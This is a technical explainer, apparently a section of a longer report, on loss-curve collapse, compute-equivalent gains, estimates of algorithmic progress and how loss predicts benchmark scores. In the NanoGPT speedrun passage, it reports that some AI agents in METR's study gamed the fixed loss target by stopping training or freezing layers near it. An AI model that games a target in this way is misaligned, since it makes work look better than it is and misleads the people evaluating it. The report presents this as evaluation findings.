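A team needs the expected shape of the loss curve, not just a forecast of the final loss, to know where the loss should be at 40% of the run. Qiu and colleagues found that loss curves from models of different sizes can have almost exactly the same shape, even though they cover different ranges and last for different lengths of time.

They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters. The models predicted the next token in generated images or the next move in chess games. Each model trained for about the length that made best use of compute at its size. The researchers then plotted progress as a fraction of the run and rescaled the loss:

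normalised loss = (current loss − floor) / (final loss − floor)

Every curve ends at 1, and a value of 1.2 means that the model has 20% more removable loss than it will have at the end of training. After this adjustment, the curves nearly overlapped, which the researchers call collapse.

The scaling law from the first section explains part of this result. Its two removable terms are the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited training. When a developer divides compute between them in the best way, the terms keep a fixed ratio at the end of every run, whatever the model's size. If their exponents are equal, the terms themselves are equal, and each can be called e. At a fraction x of the run, the size term is still e, but the training term is e × x^−b. The normalised loss is then

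(e × x^−b + e) / 2e = (x^−b + 1) / 2

The model's size affects only e, which cancels. With the exponent of 0.353 from the C4 fit, the normalised loss at 40% of the run is 1.19 for every model in the series.

This derivation assumes a constant learning rate. Decaying the rate changes the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues found that it made the collapse tighter. Late in training, sometimes for as much as the last half, the normalised curves of different models differed by less than the losses of a single model trained repeatedly with different random seeds. Dividing by each run's own final loss removes much of the random variation that persists through that run.

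The alignment is sensitive to mistakes in scaling. In a separate test on simpler networks, the researchers used the same learning rate for every model width instead of adjusting it. The normalised curves separated, even among small models whose final losses were almost the same as those of properly adjusted models. A team that checked only the final losses of its small runs could have missed the problem until it trained a larger model.

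Images and chess games are some distance from ordinary text, and the models were tiny. Bergsma and colleagues extended the finding to text, with models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a range of about 1,000 times in compute. They then trained a family called Celerity, from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, whose curves also collapsed. Three things had to match across sizes:

- the shape of the learning-rate schedule
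- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the optimizer's timescale, roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its weight updates

The timescale equals the batch size divided by the product of the learning rate, the weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero) and the total number of training tokens. Bergsma and colleagues aligned the curves best by dividing each one by its final loss without subtracting a floor, whereas Qiu and colleagues needed to subtract one. Skipping the subtraction is convenient for a company that does not know the floor of its test text.

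A team can use a shared curve to detect a fault in a run that is still in progress. It can estimate the run's final loss by dividing the current loss by the value on the reference curve.

| Fraction of run | Reference curve | Current loss | Implied final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.06 | 0.954 | 0.900 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 0.942 | 0.906 |

The implied final loss should stay the same throughout the run, but it has risen, so something has slowed the run's progress since the halfway point. The ordinary loss curve looks healthy 60% of the way through because the loss is still falling.

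When Cerebras trained its 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model, a numerical fault appeared as a departure from the shared curve well before the raw loss began to rise. A team that finds such a fault late has to discard more training or accept a worse model.

A run can depart from the curve even when nothing is wrong with it. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models do not collapse onto one another, because Meta varied the tokens per parameter and the optimizer timescale across sizes. With more tokens per parameter, a curve drops earlier and stays flat for longer. The two invented models would have the same problem, since the older one trained on 40 tokens per parameter and the new one will train on 50.

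The reference curve should therefore come from smaller runs of the new method rather than from the predecessor. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model one tenth the size trains on one tenth of the text, so it needs only one hundredth of the compute. No public results yet show whether the collapse holds for models hundreds of times larger than Celerity.

### Spikes, changes during training and random variation

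Even a carefully aligned comparison can go wrong if something disturbs one of the runs. The most visible disturbance is a spike, a sudden jump in the loss. Some spikes disappear without intervention. Others leave the model worse off, and the team may have to restart from an earlier snapshot. Bergsma and colleagues note that deciding whether a run has recovered still takes human judgment. Written criteria can be vague. Meta, for example, reported that the Llama 2 curves "did not show any sign of saturation", without explaining how to recognise saturation. A snapshot taken during a spike is useless for comparing models, so the team should wait until the loss has returned to its earlier trend.

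Changes in the training text are harder to see. Many developers now train on a broad mixture for most of the run, then switch to shorter stages with more of the text they consider most valuable, as Yamaguchi and colleagues describe. Others add mathematics, code or even benchmark training examples near the end. The final drop in the predecessor's loss may therefore come from both learning-rate decay and the change of text. A decay branch that continues with the broad mixture would reproduce only the effect of the decay and make the new model look too weak. The branch should use the text planned for the end of the new run, though even then the comparison tests the whole training method, including the choice of text.

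Increasing the batch size can also produce a misleading drop in loss. Larger batches average out more of the noise in each update, so the loss can fall for much the same reason as it does under learning-rate decay, without the model learning any faster. In experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, changing the batch size altered the shape of the curve in the same way as changing the learning rate or weight decay, as long as the optimizer's timescale changed by the same amount. Batch size also distorts any chart that plots loss against training steps, because a step with twice the batch size covers twice the text.

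Repeated text undermines the comparison at equal tokens. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and estimated how much a repeated token was worth compared with a new one. They replace the number of tokens D in the scaling law with

D + η × D′

D is now the number of distinct tokens, D′ is the number of repeated tokens, and η is the value of a repeated token, normally between 0 and 1. The fitted η falls as the model grows, as the number of distinct tokens per parameter rises, and as the developer repeats the text more often.

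Suppose a model of 600 million parameters reads 12 billion distinct tokens five times, for a total of 60 billion. The constants published by Qin and colleagues give η a value of about 0.63 for the four extra passes, so the run is worth only about 42 billion new tokens. Further passes would add less and less, and the total value would approach a limit of about 60 billion new tokens. A second model that read 60 billion distinct tokens would have a clear advantage, though a chart aligned by tokens would show the two as equal. These constants are quite uncertain, and applying them to models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a very long extrapolation.

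Finally, two runs with identical settings but different random seeds end with slightly different losses, because the seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the text. Qiu and colleagues measured this variation by training with five seeds. Developers can't do this for the largest models, so they have to estimate the variation from smaller runs and assume that it doesn't grow with model size.

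Modest research budgets rarely allow many repeated training runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran nearly all their configurations once and used three seeds for only one pair of settings, at 3 billion parameters. Elsewhere, they called a gain in benchmark scores stable if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation across snapshots. This filters out gains that come and go during a run, but it can't detect a random seed that happens to help one model throughout training.

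In the worked example, the new model's lead at equal tokens was about 0.015. Suppose smaller runs suggest that the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of 0.003 × √2, or about 0.004. The lead is between three and four times that size, so luck with seeds would be an unlikely explanation. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.010 instead, two runs would ordinarily differ by about as much as the lead, and the team could not tell from this measurement which model learned more from the same text.

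## Converting a loss difference into a compute-equivalent gain

At equal tokens, the new model in the worked example had a loss about 0.015 lower than its predecessor's. That difference may be enough to rule out luck, but the team can't tell from it alone whether the improvement is large. Loss falls more slowly as developers add compute, so a drop of 0.05 can take little extra compute at one point on the curve and an enormous amount at another. Laboratories therefore often convert a loss difference into compute by estimating how much more the old method would have needed to reach the new loss.

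Suppose a test text has a loss floor of 0.50, and the old method's loss approaches that floor along a power law with an exponent of 0.154. Equal drops in loss then require very different increases in compute, depending on how close the loss already is to the floor.

| Starting loss | Final loss | Compute needed, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 4 times |
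| 0.60 | 0.55 | 90 times |

The last drop removes half of the loss still above the floor, whereas the first removes only a tenth.

### Deriving the multiplier

The derivation starts from the power law that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss, rewritten with E for the floor:

L = E + kC^(-c)

C is training compute, and k and c are constants that depend on the method. The formula assumes the developer divides compute well between model size and training text. Subtracting E from both sides leaves the removable loss, kC^(-c).

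Suppose the old model reached a loss of L1 with compute C1, and a new model has a lower loss, L2. Let C2 be the compute that the old method would need to reach L2. Dividing the old method's removable loss at C1 by its removable loss at C2 eliminates k:

(L1 - E)/(L2 - E) = (C2/C1)^c

Raising both sides to the power 1/c gives the multiplier:

C2/C1 = ((L1 - E)/(L2 - E))^(1/c)

With an exponent c of 0.154, 1/c is about 6.5, so small changes in the ratio of removable losses produce large changes in compute. The calculation takes the exponent from the old method's curve and uses only the new model's final loss, so it still works if the new method follows a different power law.

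If the two models used the same amount of compute, the multiplier is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method. If the new model used more, the developer divides the multiplier by the ratio of the two budgets. In the worked example, the finished predecessor reached a loss of 0.900, and the decay branch reached 0.880 with 2.2 times as much compute. With a floor of 0.50, the old method would have needed only 1.4 times its original compute to reach 0.880. The gain is 1.4/2.2, or about 0.6, so at that point the team would have done better to scale up the old method. With a floor of 0.75, the multiplier is 2.5 and the gain is about 1.15, a modest improvement. Whether the new method looks better than the old one therefore depends on the floor, which the team may not know.

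### OpenAI's step from 0.91 to 0.76

The compute-equivalent gain calculated from OpenAI's published losses depends heavily on the exponent used, and OpenAI has not released one for its code. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), puts the exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues at 0.154. The MIT team's own experiments gave 0.093, and they note that Hoffmann's team used a different tokenizer and different data. The table applies both exponents to the drop in loss from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for the later model.

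| Assumed floor | Removable loss before and after | Multiplier with c = 0.154 | Multiplier with c = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 and 0.46 | about 6 | about 21 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 and 0.26 | about 19 | about 130 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 and 0.11 | about 270 | about 10,000 |

These figures show only that a published pair of losses, without a fitted curve, is compatible with almost any multiplier from a few to many thousands. They are not estimates of OpenAI's progress, because the exponents come from other text and other models, and the floors are guesses.

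A laboratory could get a better estimate by fitting the floor and the exponent to its own smaller runs, but some doubt would remain. The earlier forecasting example had two equally good fits, with floors of 0.60 and 0.50. For a drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76, they would give compute multipliers of about 750 and 160.

The formula also makes Pachocki's remark that smaller gains near the floor correspond to larger leaps in intelligence more precise. With an exponent of 0.154, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.75 would take 15% more compute if the floor were 0.30, and 86% more if it were 0.65. Each hundredth therefore takes a larger proportional increase in compute as the loss nears the floor. But Pachocki's claim is about ability, so it also depends on the assumption that multiplying compute keeps bringing comparable advances in what models can do, which loss measurements alone can't confirm.

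A developer can avoid estimating the floor by comparing two methods at the same loss. Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. Since the losses were equal, that figure is a ratio of two compute budgets. Magic also says that its larger model, which cost about $4 million and beat every publicly available open base model on Magic's perplexity tests, would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe. No DeepSeek model has reached that loss, so Magic extrapolated from a fitted curve, and an error in the curve's floor or exponent would make the cost estimate wrong.

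### Separating compute, algorithms and data

A multiplier between two generations of models combines the effects of everything that changed. If OpenAI's true multiplier were 19 and the later model had used five times as much compute as GPT-4, better algorithms and data would account for the remaining factor of 3.8. Researchers call actual compute multiplied by such gains "effective compute."

Outsiders usually can't do this division because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Anthropic has given only an upper limit, saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A policy that limits raw compute would miss gains in efficiency, which a METR employee quoted in thezvi considers a very large part of the recent acceleration.

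Splitting the remaining factor between algorithms and data is harder. A team can train the same architecture on the old and new collections and compare the losses, but some of the apparent efficiency gain may only reflect a closer match to the test text. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their own experiments partly for this reason. They cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, with a claimed factor of ten for the comparison's own collection, DCLM. They also cite a September 2026 podcast, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, so the share is in dispute.

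The gains from individual improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues removed several modern components from a small model one at a time and multiplied the separate gains, which gave a combined gain of 21.7× over an older type of network. The measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9×. A laboratory that multiplies the gains its teams measured separately can therefore overestimate the total, and there is no unique way to divide the real gain among the improvements.

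### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted versions of the scaling law, with terms for improvement over time, to hundreds of published language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year, and that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

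Historical data are hard to interpret because compute and methods improved together. A model from 2023 usually had both a larger compute budget and a better design than one from 2017, and a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues report an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the problem by using families of models that share a training recipe. It also replaces loss with a capability score calculated from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same method. Within each family, only the amount of compute should affect the score, so the slope of the scores against the logarithm of compute shows what compute alone contributes.

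There was enough data for three model families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. After subtracting the contribution of compute, the scores of the most capable models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and the exponential of 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about six each year.

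The uncertainty ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, and most of it comes from the slope. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. The researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differed so much, and they trusted its result less.

The central figure is about twice the rate in the 2024 paper, but it also includes improvements in post-training, because it is based on the benchmark scores of finished models. The most capable models since late 2024 have all been reasoning models, which owe much of their strength to post-training. Estimates from loss are therefore a better guide to how fast pretraining alone has improved.

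### Gains that grow with compute

Both of those estimates assume that an improvement gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by treating the gain as a function of compute. They define f(C) as the gain at a compute budget C, where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C.

The gain stays constant as compute increases if the two methods have the same exponent, and grows if the new method's exponent is larger. If, for example, the exponents are 0.075 for the old method and 0.090 for the new, the compute the old method needs to reach the same loss rises as the new method's compute to the power 0.090/0.075, or 1.2. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets, so it rises as the new method's compute to the power 0.2. A thousandfold increase in the new method's compute makes the gain about four times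 as large.

The MIT team looked for such differences by training small models of three kinds: a modern transformer, a transformer with four components replaced by their counterparts from about 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before transformers. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million.

The two transformers had nearly identical exponents, so the newer components seem to improve efficiency by about the same factor at every size. Most of them individually improved it by a factor of less than two. The transformer and the LSTM had clearly different exponents. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, the researchers found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a removable loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. Extending the curves to typical 2017 compute budgets gave a factor of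 about 77.

They then extended them to 2023 compute budgets, estimated at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's contributed a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes they included contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. At 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period might have been only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

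These results show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference model. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. In this type of model, each token passes through only part of the network. The compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead grows with compute. But the gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at about 2, so the measured rate of progress would be zero. A claim that a laboratory's methods have become ten times as efficient therefore means little without the reference method and the amount of compute.

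*Algorithmic progress in language models* also considered changes in the exponents and found their contribution negligible. Historical data are a weak test of this because budgets and designs changed at the same time. Controlled experiments are more informative about the direction of the effect. They are less informative about its size, because the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating results from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and researchers know much less about tuning LSTMs at scale than about tuning transformers. With better settings, the LSTMs might have kept up for longer. However, when Gundlach's team altered the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain.

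A common way to model AI capability is to multiply training compute by the quality of the algorithms, so that doubling either one doubles the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case of the bias towards scale, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Even if automated research suddenly produced much better algorithms, developers would have to build up more compute before they got the full benefit. The paper treats the bias as conclusively established, which is more than experiments with 29-million-parameter models can support. Still, the possibility is serious enough to make forecasts based on a single multiplier unreliable.

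### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most laboratories keep their efficiency gains secret, but anyone can follow such gains step by step in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss reaches 3.28 on a held-out sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They started from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and can change the architecture, the optimizer and the code. Because the target loss is fixed, they can measure progress without knowing the loss floor.

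The first record, in May 2024, was about 45 minutes. By April 2026, contestants had set 82 records and brought the time below two minutes, 33 times faster than the first. Some records came from making the processors do the same arithmetic faster, so the speedup is not quite a compute-equivalent gain. Two independent analyses that started from the original GPT-2 of 2019 estimated that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

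METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas that contestants adapted from elsewhere a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress came from catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records was an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

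That history makes the contest a useful test of whether AI systems can improve pretraining by themselves. In July, METR (2026) reported giving six AI agents record number 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and asking them to beat it. Each agent could use 32 processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran the agents' solutions many times because training times vary, and an agent that keeps its best measurement will favor lucky runs.

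The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved small but real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the reruns. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of labour, for each 1% gain. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%.

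METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but both values depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people only $1,000, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160 respectively.

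Some of the agents' changes exploited the fixed loss target. One stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and another froze part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle. He would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, though he described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". A fixed loss target avoids the uncertainty about the floor, but it also rewards changes that reach that particular loss sooner without improving the method.

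Newer agents have probably done better already. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used a related track in which contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and can change only the optimizer and a few other settings. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, agents needed about 10,000 training runs to cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers a larger set of tests with 18 models, lists a best result of 2,726 steps by Claude Fable 5, about 9% below the human record of 2,990. These are the company's own results, and fewer steps do not always mean less computation, because a more elaborate optimizer can make each step slower. Still, METR's figures describe agents from the first half of 2026 working without human help, and they are a poor guide to what the newest systems can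 contribute.

### Why small gains may not carry over to large runs

A speedrun model with 124 million parameters is roughly a thousand times smaller than many commercial models. Some speedrun ideas still work at larger scale. Contestants invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun's third record, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open models, later adopted it. But a trick that saves half a second in an 85-second run may exploit something peculiar to small models or short runs. METR expects improvements to transfer when their benefits grow with scale, and expects tricks that work only at small scale to be abandoned.

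Tests at several sizes can show whether an improvement's efficiency gain changes with scale. Suppose a new method is 1.50 times as efficient as the old one in the smallest runs, 1.30 times with ten times the compute, and 1.13 times with a hundred times. The ratio falls by about 13% with each tenfold increase in compute, which a test at only the smallest size would miss. If the trend continues, the advantage will be gone at a thousand times the compute of the smallest runs, and using the method in a run a thousand times larger still would waste a lot of compute.

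The opposite error is harder to catch. An improvement with a better exponent may look unremarkable in small runs, or even do worse than the old method, so a team that discards whatever fails its first small test will miss its value at larger scale. For example, according to Gundlach and colleagues, Hoffmann's advice on model size offers almost no advantage over Kaplan's in the range of compute that Kaplan's team tested, and a substantial advantage appears only in larger runs. Laboratories with little compute may therefore be unable to recognise or benefit from some of the most valuable improvements.

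## Predicting task performance from loss

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much less compute is needed to reach a given quality of text prediction. The people who pay for a large training run also want to know how many exam questions or programming problems the finished model will solve, preferably before the run starts. Developers usually predict the loss from the planned compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and then predict the task score from that loss. Researchers disagree mostly about the second step.

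### From compute to loss to score

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They fitted a scaling law to the losses of small models. They also plotted each model's loss on C4 against its average error, the share of questions it got wrong across a set of tasks, and found that the points followed a simple curve:

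error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

L is the loss, and the researchers estimated the constants ε, k and γ from the models' results. When the loss is very high, the exponential term is close to zero, so the error is close to ε.

Suppose the constants are 0.80, 2 and 1. A model with a loss of 3.0 then gets 70% of the questions wrong, one with a loss of 2.5 gets 64% wrong, and one with a loss of 2.0 gets 53% wrong. The first 0.5 drop in loss lowers the error rate by about 6 percentage points, and the second lowers it by about 11.

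Together, the two formulas predict a model's task score from its compute budget. Gadre and colleagues tested this on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens. They predicted its average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of the compute used to train it.

Fitting the loss formula took runs totalling 2.4 × 10^19 operations, but fitting the error formula took 2.7 × 10^20 because the researchers added a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Very small models answer many questions at close to chance, so their scores give little information about the shape of the curve.

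An error in the loss forecast carries over into the score forecast, but the effect is often small. Near a loss of 2.0 in the invented fit, a loss error of 0.03 shifts the predicted score by less than one point. Extrapolating the loss-to-score curve is riskier. At the C4 floor of 1.87, the invented constants imply that even an ideal predictor of web text would get 49% of the questions wrong. Any fit of this form implies such a limit, but the models used to make the fit usually have losses far above the floor.

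### Using the loss on the correct answer

Average loss on web text predicts a model's score on a science exam only indirectly, because it covers every token in every document, and the few tokens relevant to the exam may improve faster or slower than the rest. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta instead used the log-probability of the correct answer to each test question. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, group this method with other attempts to predict loss on the task itself from compute, and then the score from that loss.

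The developer first averages each small model's loss on the correct answers and fits a trend for how this average changes with training compute. The developer then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that converts the loss into accuracy. An S-shape suits a multiple-choice test because weak models score at chance, very strong models have little left to gain, and accuracy rises most between the two.

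In this invented example with four answer options, the penalty falls by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, and the fitted curve is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + exp(10 × (penalty − 0.80)))

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Penalty on the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.02 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 84% |

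The accuracies of the two smallest runs, 26% and 32%, give little to extrapolate from, while the penalty is already falling at a steady rate. The sigmoid is less reliable because small runs cover only its lower end, so the developer needs some larger models to locate the middle and the top. If those models come from an earlier generation, they were probably trained on different text.

The penalty also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while that of the most likely wrong option rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the penalty falls but the model still answers incorrectly.

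Lourie and colleagues list OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores among earlier attempts to predict performance directly from compute, data or model size, without using loss as an intermediate step. They note that the relation was often noisy. Direct forecasts of coding scores are also difficult when small models almost never succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 100 attempts will nearly always record zero successes, and repeated zeros don't show whether the model is improving.

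### Evidence that loss predicts scores

If loss is a good guide to ability, two models with the same loss should get the same scores, however they reached that loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens, and scored each snapshot on 12 tests.

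On each test, the scores of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss. A small model late in its training scored about as well as a large model that had reached the same loss much earlier. The researchers then trained 28 smaller models from scratch for different lengths of time, each with its own learning-rate schedule, and again found that model size and training length made little difference to scores at a given loss.

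Loss tracked scores more closely on some tests than on others. The correlation between the two was −0.994 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was −0.90 on MMLU and −0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. That value applies only to the researchers' own text and tokenizer.

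All of these models were trained on the same text. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models from many organisations, with different tokenizers, designs and training data. They measured loss in bits per character on recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, and gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. The correlation between average loss and average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points.

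Predictions were better when the test text matched the task. The correlation was much weaker when the researchers used general web pages to predict mathematics scores, or code to predict general-knowledge scores. On MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93.

Huang and colleagues also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because those models appeared to have been trained on benchmark questions and scored higher than their loss predicted. The exclusion is reasonable, and it suggests that the fitted line could help identify suspicious scores. But it also makes the relation look closer than it would to someone who couldn't exclude any models. They call their result a universal principle, which is too strong for a relation that depends on choosing suitable text and that they tested only on well-trained models.

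Qin and colleagues compared models trained on each document once, models trained on the same documents repeatedly, and models trained on paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted average accuracy on five tests against held-out loss, all three kinds of run fell on a single curve. On harder tasks such as GSM8K, the models were too small to score above chance, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead, and the runs again fell on a single curve.

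One paper concludes that held-out loss predicts capability regardless of the training setting. Its experiment supports a narrower claim, since no model had more than 600 million parameters and every paraphrase came from a document in the same collection.

### Equal losses with unequal results

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed experiments in which loss could no longer distinguish between the models. They generated text from known rules or with an existing language model so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, then trained networks until their loss was close to that minimum. Most were masked language models, which fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides.

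The models had nearly the same loss but performed differently when the researchers adapted them to new tasks. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had flattened. Larger models beat smaller ones, and models trained normally beat models trained with an extra objective designed to spoil their performance on other tasks.

Two networks can make the same predictions but organise information differently inside, and some arrangements are easier to reuse. Liu and colleagues found that the better models had "flatter" solutions, meaning small changes to their weights barely altered the loss.

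Du and colleagues reply that this applies only near the floor, and that large language models are generally far above it. They also tested their models by prompting, without further training. The reply was fair for the models of 2024. It is harder to tell whether it holds for OpenAI's recent models, because the company doesn't know the floor for its code. If those models are near the floor, they could have nearly equal losses but different abilities.

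Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed the data of Gadre and colleagues task by task and found that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved along a smooth and predictable curve. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to fit.

This is compatible with the accurate forecast by Gadre and colleagues, because they predicted an average, which cancels many of the irregularities of single tasks. They also used only the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance, which excluded tasks that small models couldn't do at all. A laboratory can expect a reasonable forecast of such an average, but not of whichever task its customers or safety staff care about most.

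Changing the text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public collection. At a given loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but at a given loss on program code, the C4 models did better.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 contains very little. A model trained on C4 must be larger or train longer to predict code as well as a model trained on RedPajama, and the extra size or training also helps it with conversation. The same effect could distort OpenAI's loss history on code.

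Details of the test can also change how scores vary with loss. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

### What each study held fixed

Differences between the experiments explain why the two groups of results seem to conflict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as finding that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if developers change the scale, training settings, architecture or tokenizer.

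| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Model size, training length | Training text, tokenizer, architecture | Equal loss, equal scores |
| Qin and colleagues | Model size, repetition, paraphrasing | Source of the text | Equal loss, equal scores |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Scale, settings, architecture, tokenizer | Training text | Equal loss, equal capability |
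| Lourie and colleagues | Training text, test text | Tasks | Comparisons can reverse |
| Liu and colleagues | Training length, model size, algorithm | Training text, loss near the floor | Equal loss, unequal transfer |
| Huang and colleagues | Almost everything | Test text, amount of context | Close relation, typical error of 3.1 points |

Differences in training text explain most of the disagreement over how well loss predicts task scores. Loss predicts scores reliably when the text stays the same, but less reliably when it changes.

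Huang and colleagues seem to be an exception, because their models were trained on different text and the relation was still close. But they averaged over many benchmarks, matched the test text to the tasks, and compared models that were far apart in ability. A typical error of 3.1 points matters little when models differ by 30 points, but it is enough to put them in the wrong order when they differ by 2.

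Du and colleagues found that model size made no difference to task performance at a given loss, but Liu and colleagues found that it did. Either the models' distance from the lowest possible loss or the method of testing could explain the disagreement, and neither experiment separates the two.

A laboratory nearly always changes its training data from one model generation to the next, so it can't safely reuse the old relation between loss and score and should refit it on small models trained on the new data. Outsiders can't do this. When OpenAI describes what its models could do at particular losses, it is comparing models that probably learned from very different text.

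### Noise in benchmark scores

Even a perfect formula would have to predict a task score that fluctuates during training. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, through training on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They tested snapshots of the models on nine kinds of task.

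For the largest model, the average score on multiple-choice questions over the last fifth of the snapshots was 0.507, with a standard deviation of 0.029. If the snapshots varied independently, two of them would typically differ by about 4 percentage points (0.029 × √2). A team that compared one snapshot with one earlier model could easily mistake a difference of this size for progress.

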